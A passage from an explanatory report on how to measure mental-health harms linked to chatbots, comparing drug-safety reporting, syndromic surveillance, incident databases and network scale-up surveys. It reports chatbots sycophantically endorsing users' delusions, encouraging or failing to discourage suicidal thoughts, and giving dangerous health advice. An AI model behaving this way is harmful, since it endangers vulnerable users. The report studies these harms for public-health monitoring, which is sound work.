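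The raters coded 102 of the 185 reports as describing delusions, although they had often disagreed at first. In 58 of the 102 the person had grandiose beliefs, such as that they had a special mission, and in 35 they felt persecuted. According to 50 of the 102 reports, the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 105 people became isolated, 61 lost a relationship, 39 went into hospital and 31 lost a job. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide.

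Morrin and colleagues call this "preliminary signal detection" and say that it does not show how common such harms are or what caused them. Dividing the four suicides by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users would make the risk look far too low, while concluding from the 102 delusions among 185 reports that 55% of chatbot users become deluded would greatly exaggerate it. Both calculations treat the people who found a support group's website and filled in its form as if they represented all users.

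Timing is the best lead for investigators. Only 86 reports dated the start of the harm, but most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to remember earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain the cluster. The form may have contributed too, since it opened in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer were easy to remember.

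The form collects most of what a valid drug report needs. The version for relatives has fields for a name, the affected person's age and country, the platform, the kind of harm and the date. But it has no field for the model, so no one can tell from the reports whether the people harmed that spring had been using the updated GPT-4o. The support group also removed identifying details before sharing the data. This protected people's privacy but prevented the King's College team from asking follow-up questions or confirming a diagnosis.

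The reports are also a poor basis for calculating a PRR. They cover several harms and platforms, but everyone who filled in the form was reporting damage to someone's mental health, so there are no unrelated harms for comparison. ChatGPT accounts for 126 reports, Character.AI for 15, Gemini for eight and Claude for seven. A few more or fewer reports of delusions for the smaller products would change the result greatly.

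### When drug-safety researchers tried social media

Support groups reach few people, but millions write about their health on social media. Drug-safety researchers hoped these posts would reveal side effects sooner than official reports.

In *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016) compared 998 posts on a patient review site with 69,003 reports in the FDA's database, all about atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause muscle pain. Only 2.5% of the accounts of pain on the review site were serious, compared with 38.2% of those sent to the FDA.

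The largest test came from WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, drug companies and universities. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, collected millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that mentioned any of 75 drugs. They ran the same statistical methods on the posts and on reports from the same years in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The methods included simple counting, the PRR and the information component, a related measure that is more cautious when there are few reports.

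The team judged the results against 200 safety signals the project had validated and 62 changes the FDA had made to drug labels. They calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real side effect than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
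|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, project's signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, FDA label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Project's signals detected early, at best | 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| FDA label changes detected early, at best | 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

The Twitter and Facebook posts did no better than chance, and the official reports were far from perfect but clearly better. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad statistical screening of the two platforms "performs poorly" with the methods then available, and they advised against it if it meant doing less of other drug-safety work.

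Part of the problem was the software that read the posts. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2024 review of 60 studies, notes that WEB-RADR recognized side effects mainly by matching strings of text. The reviewers consider this method very basic even for its time and think it severely weakens the project's conclusion. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums Than in the French Pharmacovigilance Database but Provide More Unexpected Reactions* supports a narrower use of posts, which is to raise an alarm about unexpected reactions.

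Language models remove much of the reading problem. A current model can identify "the walls started talking to me after the new pills" as a description of a hallucination, which a search for the word would miss. Models can also help with expert review. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), four AI agents gathered and weighed evidence on 1,562 pairs of drugs and reactions, and a human assessor then scored each pair on the Naranjo scale. The final classification matched human experts' classification in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa was only 0.27 on whether something else could have caused the reaction. These were official reports in a standard format, and social media posts usually contain less information about the patient.

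WEB-RADR's poor result is therefore weak evidence about what a search for signals could achieve today. Its advice also depended on regulators having a better source to spend their time on, VigiBase, and chatbots have no equivalent. But even if a language model reads the posts better, they can't give a rate, because some harms are never posted about and the posts don't show how many people used a chatbot without coming to harm.

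### Where chatbots differ from drugs

Several things that drug-safety staff take for granted are missing for chatbots:

- There is no fixed dose. A tablet contains a known number of milligrams. The King's College raters defined intensive use as most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. But eight hours of help with programming is a different exposure from eight hours of talk about a divine mission.
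- The product changes without notice. A drug's composition normally stays the same, and a batch number can identify a faulty delivery. A company can change how a chatbot behaves overnight while its name stays the same, and the user may not know.
- There is no product code. "ChatGPT" can mean any of several models, with or without memory, and other companies build apps on the same models under their own names. Two reports about one model may seem to concern different products.
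- No one prescribes a chatbot. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient's history, can watch for side effects and can report them. Prescription records also show roughly how many people take the drug. With a chatbot, often the only witnesses are the user and perhaps a relative.
- There is no label that lists known side effects. Under the drug rules a reaction is unexpected if the label doesn't mention it, so every chatbot harm would be unexpected, and the distinction would no longer help staff to pick out new dangers.

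The evidence is better in one respect, because a chat log preserves the conversation word for word. Chung and colleagues found that 34 of 61 articles drew mainly on logs or screenshots, and only one drew mainly on police or medical records. Reviewers of such articles may know exactly what the chatbot wrote and still be unsure whether the person was ill.

### How strict the rule should be

The FDA's older guidance said that nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a reaction occurs. Its current disclaimer says that this "cannot be determined from this reporting system alone". The word "alone" suggests that a researcher might be able to calculate a rate with separate evidence about how many people use a product and what share of harms they report. For chatbots, evidence on use is improving, but there is almost no evidence on reporting, so the older, stricter wording is safer for now.

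Even under the strict version of this view, public reports can establish a minimum number of cases. If investigators confirm 40 separate cases, at least 40 people had the condition while using a chatbot. But most public accounts are unconfirmed, so even this minimum is currently uncertain.

A more serious weakness is that the slow harms missing from news databases may never raise an alarm. Loneliness is so common that if chatbots made it 10% more common, few people would see anything to report. A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that chatbots don't cause gradual, ordinary harms.

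Public reports have already raised an alarm about delusions and suicide. More reports of the same kind would add little unless they revealed something new, such as a dangerous model version or a group of users at special risk. The next step in the drug-safety procedure is a follow-up study in a population of known size.

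## The view that changes over time can be trusted more than totals

Follow-up studies are slow, and families, doctors and regulators want to know sooner whether the harm is growing. On this view, public reports can show this, even though they can't give a rate. If a helpline hears about one harm in a hundred, its total is far too low, but the total still doubles when the number of harms doubles, as long as that share stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues base their method for monitoring AI incidents on this idea, and health agencies rely on it to spot outbreaks.

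### When a bias cancels

Recorded reports (R) are the product of exposure (E), harm per unit of exposure (h) and the chance of a report (p). Dividing the second year's reports by the first year's gives:

R₂ ÷ R₁ = (E₂ ÷ E₁) × (h₂ ÷ h₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁)

If the chance that a harm is reported stays the same, the last fraction is 1. Suppose reports triple from 300 to 900 while the number of users doubles. Harm per user has then risen by half, whether people report 3% of harms or 0.03%.

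If the chance of a report also rose by half, perhaps after a well-publicized lawsuit, harm per user hasn't changed. Small changes can add up to an increase that large. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and the report must fit the database's definition. If the chance of passing each step rises by 10%, the chance of passing all six rises by 77%.

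Mistaken reports distort the growth rate as well as the totals, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it. If 200 of 300 reports are mistaken in the first year and 200 of 600 in the second, the total doubles but real cases quadruple, from 100 to 400.

The average chance that a harm is reported can also change because the mix of harms changes. Suppose people report one in ten suicidal crises but only one in 1,000 cases of emotional dependence. If there are 1,000 crises every year and dependence doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 cases, reports rise by only 50%, from 200 to 300. Analysts can avoid this problem by tracking each kind of harm separately.

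### Syndromic surveillance

Syndromic surveillance means watching for unusual rises in data available before a diagnosis. A typical source is the "chief complaint", the few words a nurse writes down when a patient arrives at an emergency department. *Syndromic Surveillance* (2024), from the US Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, also lists urgent care centers, poison control centers and weather stations. Other systems use calls to health lines or internet searches. Pennsylvania's health department wrote code to identify emergency visits for RSV, influenza and COVID-19, and its weekly reports showed RSV peaking first, in mid-November 2022.

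Most people with a virus never go to an emergency department, but the share who go is usually about the same this week as last week. The data also arrive quickly. In 2010, Australian health authorities raised an alert about reactions to a flu vaccine. A later analysis found that calls to a health line could have revealed the problem four weeks earlier.

Analysts often divide the number of visits for a condition by all visits, so that a busy week or a new hospital in the system doesn't look like an outbreak. The CDC's national program reports mental-health visits this way. These visits rose from 5,129 per 100,000 emergency visits in January to 5,328 in the following months, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* (2026).

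To decide whether a rise is unusual, analysts need a baseline, the level they would expect if nothing had changed. One simple rule uses the previous eight weeks and raises an alarm when the new count exceeds this threshold:

threshold = mean of the previous eight weeks + 3 × their standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the weekly counts vary. Suppose the hospitals in a region search their triage notes for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In the first eight weeks they find 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 5, 6 and 4 visits. The table shows the next three weeks.

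| Week | Visits | Mean of previous eight weeks | Standard deviation | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 8.9 | No |
| 10 | 12 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 11 | 13 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 14.7 | No |

Week 11 has the highest count but triggers no alarm, because the jump in week 10 is now part of the baseline and has raised both the mean and the standard deviation. A gap between the baseline and the newest week solves this. With a two-week gap, the baseline for week 11 would be weeks 1 to 8, and its 13 visits would exceed the threshold of 8.9.

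With such a short baseline, chance alone sets off the rule roughly once every 80 weeks for a single term. An agency that watched 50 unrelated terms would have a false alarm about every other week.

The rule also misses slow growth. A count that grows by 2% a week nearly triples in a year, but each week's count is only about 9% above the mean of the previous eight weeks. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 1.8% a week on average between January 2024 and December 2025. If harm grew at the same pace, the rule would probably never set off an alarm, so analysts would also have to compare each week with the same week a year earlier.

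A real alarm shows that mentions have jumped, but harm may not have increased. In the example, a television documentary in week 9 might have led nurses to ask patients about chatbots for the first time. To check this, the hospitals could search the same notes for mentions of video games and social media. If those mentions jumped too, nurses are probably asking more about technology in general.

### Has anyone searched for chatbot terms?

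No health agency or hospital network appears to have published a routine search of emergency-department complaints for chatbot terms. The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers searched patient records for individual studies and did not monitor new data every week. Hutnyan wrote in *Patient use of AI chatbots* (September 2026) that the medical profession still knows "next to nothing" about patients who use general-purpose chatbots for their own care.

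Searching by exposure is possible in principle. In Oregon, Kuspis, Jagger and colleagues (2018) looked for emergency and urgent care visits that might be related to toxic algae in lakes and other waters. A patient who became ill after swimming may well mention the lake, but someone who hears voices may not mention a chatbot unless a nurse asks.

Poison centers could be useful for counting cases of dangerous advice, such as that of the patient who took sodium bromide. RAND (2026) says the US National Poison Data System offers near-real-time surveillance of reported exposures. California's poison control system has warned people not to rely on chatbots to judge whether an exposure is dangerous (Lassen News, *California Poison Control System warns*), but the warning does not include a count of people harmed.

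Childline, a British helpline for children, has the closest thing to a routine search. Martin (2026) reports in *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* that AI, chatbots or related terms came up in 367 counseling sessions between April and September 2025, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. Of the 367 sessions, 191 were about wellbeing, which includes suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Some children had used AI to plan long fasts.

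These figures count mentions rather than cases. The NSPCC, the charity that runs Childline, produces similar figures for social media by searching counselors' notes for keywords, and the results include neutral and positive mentions (NSPCC, *The government must be tougher on social media platforms*). Searches for AI terms also pick up harms unrelated to chatbots. Bancroft's *Criminals using AI images to extort children, new NSPCC chief says* (2025) describes a 16-year-old boy who contacted Childline because someone had put his face on a naked body and was demanding £200.

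Growing use could explain much of the fourfold rise. ChatGPT had about 2.7 times as many weekly users in mid-2025 as in mid-2024, based on interpolation between published figures. If use among British children grew at the same rate, mentions per user rose by about half. A change in what children tell counselors, or in what counselors write down, could explain that increase.

The chance that a harm is counted is probably changing. Casey's *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (October 2026) reported that chatbots were referring more young people to an Irish helpline, and that these young people were in greater distress. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) describes callers to British abuse services who said that ChatGPT had sent them. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that AI services sent just over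 1 million visits to the 100 leading mental-health websites in July 2025, up from about 230,700 a year earlier.

A safer chatbot could therefore make the numbers look worse. If an update makes the chatbot more likely to refer suicidal users to a helpline, the helpline will hear about chatbots more often even if fewer users come to harm. Counselors may not be able to tell referrals from harms, since OpenAI does not give crisis lines access to users' conversations. Helplines would have to record whether callers said the chatbot had helped them, harmed them or only given them the number.

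Helplines should also publish their total number of contacts. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* reports that more people in the US texted the service in 2025 than in any earlier year, so mentions of almost any subject could have risen.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known example of a trend that was accurate until the bias changed. According to *Social media*, a review of online tools for tracking outbreaks, Google tested 50 million common search queries against the CDC's record of doctor visits for flu-like illness. It kept the 45 that matched best and combined them in a simple model:

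log odds of a flu visit = a + b × log odds of a flu search

The log odds of an event are the logarithm of its odds, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Google chose the constants a and b to fit past data, so the model depended on a stable relation between being ill and searching.

Google Flu Trends' estimates were at first about 97% accurate compared with CDC data. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that they were also available one to two weeks before the official figures. But the model missed the first wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic in 2009, and in the 2012–13 season it greatly overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks late. David Lazer and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011.

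*Social media* gives two explanations for the overestimates. Flu was prominent in the news, so more people searched for it, and the model couldn't distinguish these searches from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. News coverage had changed the number of searches per case of flu. Coverage of "AI psychosis" could likewise change the number of searches and helpline calls about chatbots per case of harm.

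Google repaired the model after each failure. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, compared the original with an updated version from September 2009. During the summer wave of the pandemic, the correlation with official data was 0.29 for the original and 0.95 for the update. The comparison favours the update, because Google built it using data from the start of the pandemic. Despite this good fit, the model failed again in 2012–13.

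Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, from 2019, argues that the service's reputation for failure is "probably misplaced". The researchers corrected each week's estimate using search estimates and official figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

Researchers could correct the flu estimates based on searches because the CDC kept counting doctor visits, which showed how far the estimates had drifted. Harms from chatbot conversations have no such independent count, so if publicity raised both helpline mentions and news reports, researchers would have no way to correct for it.

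### How the incident databases collect reports

The two public databases that Mengesha and colleagues use both group news articles about the same event into one entry, but they find the articles differently. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit them, and human editors decide what to include. It had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Of 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so the count could change noticeably if a few of them lost interest or started searching for a new subject.

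The OECD monitor is largely automatic. It takes groups of articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Because the software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, an article published a week after the first reports may become a separate incident. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months can therefore add several entries for one death.

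Both databases also contain entries that summarize many cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* covers "dozens of cases" and has articles attached in several languages. One of these articles explains how to connect other apps to ChatGPT.

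### A framework for comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues try to deal with these problems by making analysts state exactly what they are comparing. Each analysis starts with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject (who or what is at risk), O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count and T is the timeframe. For example, an analyst might ask, "Among US teenagers who use companion chatbots every day, how many go to a hospital for self-harm per year?"

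The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available kind of evidence:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as an official register.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources. For harm, incident databases provide a minimum, because the true number can't be lower than the number of confirmed events.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts.
- Tier 4 is abstention. The analyst gives no estimate if the experts can't agree or if their range covers more than a factor of 100.

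The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure is rising. The two trends together give one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
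| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue what is working |

If the analyst can't establish the trends, the answer is "unclassifiable". This was the result in three of the paper's five case studies, those on cyberattacks, facial recognition and deepfake scams. Allowing this answer is one of the framework's strengths, since a forced answer would look as reliable as one backed by good evidence.

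### The case study on self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared the number of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A search of the AI Incident Database returned two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides. It returned 12 for 2025, which put the total number of harms at 10,014 or more. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests in which nobody was necessarily hurt, and three were composite reports. The OECD monitor had eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After cleaning, these came to one incident for 2024 and three for 2025.

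Harm grew threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or more than 5,000-fold, depending on the database and counting method. Mengesha and colleagues say that these figures at least all show an increase. But their software is supposed to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

Their main estimates come from other sources. To estimate exposure, they took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the US, and used web traffic to scale the number up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For every week and every chatbot, they used OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

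To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of these conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
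| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence. The average conversation became less dangerous, but the number of conversations grew so much that the total number of bad replies rose.

The number of conversations appears in both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so it almost cancels when one is divided by the other. If OpenAI's 0.15% should be 0.3% in both years, both totals double and the last row stays the same. This makes the trend more trustworthy than the totals, but it also means that the fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test scores. The database entries had almost no effect on the result, so the case study does not show that trends in public reports are reliable.

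The test scores are also biased, because OpenAI chose challenging conversations for the tests. Chatbots probably did better in ordinary ones, so the estimate of 4 million bad replies is probably too high. The downward trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years. But if OpenAI improved its newer models mainly on the kind of conversation in its tests, the real improvement was smaller. The 60% for early 2024 is a guess, because there were no scores for models before GPT-4o. A yearly average would also hide a brief surge in harm, such as the one that some people suspect followed a GPT-4o update in spring 2025.

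Another OpenAI figure gives a rough check. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* quotes the company as saying the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o in a test with 630 items. If that reduction applied from August 2025 onward, the share of undesired replies for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, and their number would be about 5 million instead of 4 million. The share would still be well below the 60% of 2024, so the choice of test affects the direction of change less than it affects the total.

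Mengesha and colleagues also simulated the uncertainty, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain, so these weights aren't ordinary probabilities. Without that adjustment, mitigating would get about 82% and escalating about 14%. They also treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although one estimate was based on the other.

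The framework gives a firmer answer when the reporting is better. In the case study on self-driving vehicles, US crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. Regulators have required companies to report such crashes since 2021, so the chance that a crash was reported probably changed little between the two years. No comparable rule applies to news stories about chatbots.

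## The view that rough rates can be worked out from indirect reports

A health department can't work out from a trend how many people need help. In a city of a million people, an incidence of 1 in 10,000 a year means 100 new cases of AI-associated psychosis, which might justify a specialist clinic, while an incidence of 1 in a million means one new case. The department has to decide about the clinic even if no one has done a good study. On this view, it should use a rough estimate, because even one that is wrong by a factor of five is good enough to tell 100 cases from one. The analyst has to state every assumption so that others can replace the ones they doubt.

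Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) have already made a rough estimate of exposure. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, they put the share of AI users who turn to AI for this support at about 27%, although existing reports ranged from 3% to 70%. They warn that the sources and definitions differ too much for a precise figure. Analysts have less evidence about harm, so they have to use what friends and relatives have noticed, or incomplete lists of cases.

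### Asking people about the people they know

In the network scale-up method, researchers ask a sample of people how many cases they know and divide the total by the number of people they know:

share of the population affected = cases that respondents know ÷ people that respondents know

In *From hidden populations to social structure*, a review of 301 publications, Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski (2026) report that the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and three colleagues introduced the method in 1989 to estimate how many people had died in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. Feehan and Salganik (2014) give an example in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*. If respondents have 100,000 acquaintances between them, and 5,000 of those inject drugs, the method estimates that 5% of the population injects drugs.

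The method suits rare conditions. A survey that asked 4,000 people about themselves would on average find less than one case of a condition that affects 1 in 10,000. If each of them reports on 150 other people, the survey covers 600,000 people and should find about 60 cases. The method can also pick up people who don't realize they are ill.

Few people can say how many people they know, so researchers ask how many they know in groups whose size is on record. In *How Many People Do You Know?*, McCormick, Salganik and Zheng give the example of a respondent who knows three of the 3.6 million American women who gave birth in the past year. Assuming the respondent knows the same share of all 300 million Americans, they know about 250 people. An estimate from one group is very imprecise, and Bernard and his colleagues later recommended asking about at least 20 groups. McCormick and colleagues used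 people with each of 12 first names as their groups and estimated that American adults knew 611 people on average, with a median of 472. They counted someone as known only if the respondent had had some contact with them in the past two years.

Several things can go wrong:

- Respondents may not know that an acquaintance belongs to the group, or may not want to say so. In Ukraine, *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’* produced figures for groups at risk of HIV that looked too low beside other data, and the researchers suspected both problems.
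- Acquaintances cluster. Respondents in the American survey knew one man in prison on average, but the variance was 8. It would have been about 1 if prisoners' acquaintances had been spread evenly. A sample that misses the affected circles gives too low a figure.
- Memory is selective. People forget some of the Michaels they know, but they report too many acquaintances who died by suicide.
- People in the hidden group may have fewer acquaintances than others, so fewer respondents know them. This is likely for AI-associated psychosis, since more than half of the people in the King's College accounts had become isolated.
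- Respondents may report someone who isn't a case. Feehan and Salganik note that earlier scale-up researchers seem to have overlooked this error, which pushes the estimate up.

Lubbers and colleagues argue that the method's mediocre reputation in public health comes partly from studies that used outdated formulas. They also warn that many studies have small or unrepresentative samples.

### A survey of 4,156 blog readers

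Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied a simple version of the method to chatbots in 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he describes asking his readers whether anyone "close to" them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. He didn't reveal the subject in advance, so readers with a story to tell had no special reason to take part, as they would with a support group's web form.

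Of the 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases between them. Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly incidence, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

Sampling error is fairly small. For a count of rare, independent events, the standard error is about the square root of the count. Here the count is 77, so the standard error is about 9 and the 95% range is about 60 to 94 cases. The table compares this with the effect of changing the assumed number of acquaintances.

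| People each respondent reported on | Estimate from 77 cases | 95% range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 5,200 |
| 150 (Alexander's assumption) | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 6,600 to 1 in 10,400 |
| 300 | 1 in 16,200 | 1 in 13,300 to 1 in 20,800 |
| 611 (the American average) | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 42,000 |

Sampling error makes the highest plausible estimate about 1.6 times the lowest, but changing the assumed number of acquaintances from 75 to 611 changes the estimate eightfold. The average of 611 would be the wrong number to use if everyone kept to Alexander's definition, but a reader who had heard about an acquaintance's breakdown may have reported it without checking whether that person was among their 100 closest friends.

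Alexander also considered whether readers with friends in common had counted the same case twice. They would have counted the same healthy friends twice as well, so the overlap makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it up or down.

The time period and the denominator are bigger problems. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and if the cases were spread evenly over two years, the yearly incidence would be about 1 in 16,000. The 623,400 people also include many who don't use chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly. If half of the acquaintances were users, the original rate of 1 in 8,000 people would become 1 in 4,000 users.

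Alexander then estimated how many cases fit a strict definition, under which the person is now fully psychotic and had no earlier psychosis or obvious risk factor. He could code 66 of the descriptions that readers gave. He set aside six because the person didn't really seem psychotic, for example someone who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. The other 60 fell into four groups:

| Alexander's category | Cases |
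|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and had only become somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

Six of 60 is 10%, so Alexander put the strict incidence at 1 in 100,000 a year. With only six cases, the 95% range for that share is about 5% to 20%, which gives an incidence between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 50,000 even if the loose estimate is exactly right. He also counted a person as having no risk factor whenever the reader didn't mention one. A reader describing a co-worker may well not know about a breakdown ten years ago, so some of the six may have had risk factors.

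The descriptions also suggest that the loose figure counts too many cases. The six people who did not seem psychotic and the 16 who were only eccentric make up a third of the 66. If the same share of all 77 cases is removed, about 51 remain, or 1 in 12,000.

### Would friends notice?

Alexander checked his method by asking his readers how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin. From their answers, he estimated that 1.2% of people were named Michael, compared with an actual rate of 1.3% among Americans, and that 0.3% had an identical twin, compared with an actual rate of 0.4%.

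These are good checks on the assumed 150 acquaintances. If readers had been thinking of 300 people, they would have reported about twice as many Michaels. The number of Michaels reported implies about 138 acquaintances and the number of twins about 113, which would put the rate of AI psychosis at 1 in 7,500 or 1 in 6,100, respectively. But two groups are far fewer than the recommended 20. Michael is also a poor choice, because people tend to forget some of the Michaels they know. McCormick and colleagues recommend rarer names, each belonging to 0.1% to 0.2% of the population.

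The checks can't show whether friends would notice a delusion. Almost everyone knows their friends' first names, which is why McCormick and colleagues used names to measure network size. The estimated number of Michaels would be accurate even if friends noticed only one delusion in ten.

Some evidence suggests that many would not notice. Of the 90 second-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, 40 came from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners, but only eight from friends. Friends may have noticed but not felt that it was their place to report, though they probably also saw less. The Washington Times (2026) reported that nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought emotional support from chatbots, and that most had told nobody. In a survey described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, people who scored higher on a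 scale of delusional thinking were more likely to hide how much they used AI from family and therapists.

Feehan and Salganik show how to correct for these errors. If the survey can reach anyone in the population, their correction comes to:

corrected rate = basic rate × r ÷ (d × t)

Here r is the share of reported cases that are real, d is the ratio of the number of acquaintances affected people have to the number other people have, and t is the share of affected people's acquaintances who would report the case. The corrected rate is about 1 in 2,500 if two-thirds of Alexander's cases are real, affected people have 70% as many acquaintances as others, and 30% of those acquaintances would report the case. It falls to about 1 in 12,000 if half of the cases are real, affected people have 90% as many acquaintances as others, and 80% of those acquaintances would report the case.

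Researchers can estimate d and t by interviewing people from the hidden group. They might ask, "How many widowers do you know?" and then, "How many of them know that you inject drugs?" A support group could ask its members similar questions about their delusions. Its members have probably been more open than most people who have had delusions, so the estimate of t would be too high and the corrected rate too low.

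Another solution is to ask people only about their partners and close relatives, whose problems they are more likely to notice. But if each of Alexander's readers had reported on five people instead of 150, he could have expected only two or three cases. He would have needed about 125,000 respondents to find 77.

The wording of the question may matter even more. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 13.7% of respondents said they had observed "reality-distorting effects" from AI in a close friend or partner. That is eight times the share of Alexander's readers who reported a case, even though his question covered many more people. If each respondent had ten close friends, at least 1 in 73 of those friends would be affected, more than 100 times Alexander's estimate. Much of the gap must come from the survey's looser description, which could include a friend who has merely picked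 up a strange theory.

Alexander defended his figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is a reasonable one for delusions obvious enough for friends to notice. It is strong evidence against very low rates, because if only one person in a million were affected, his readers would probably have known of one case or none, and nearly all of the 77 reported cases would have to be mistakes. The evidence against high rates is much weaker, since nobody knows how many delusions stay hidden. The strict figure depends on six second-hand stories, so a health department shouldn't plan around it.

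### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that lists of patients can take the place of the catches, with names instead of tags. The simplest version is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

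estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both lists

Suppose that a support group has a list of 200 people who developed AI-associated psychosis in one country last year, and that a researcher has found 60 such people in news stories. Twelve people are on both lists. The group's list therefore contains 20% of the news cases. If it also contains 20% of all cases, there are 1,000:

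(200 × 60) ÷ 12 = 1,000

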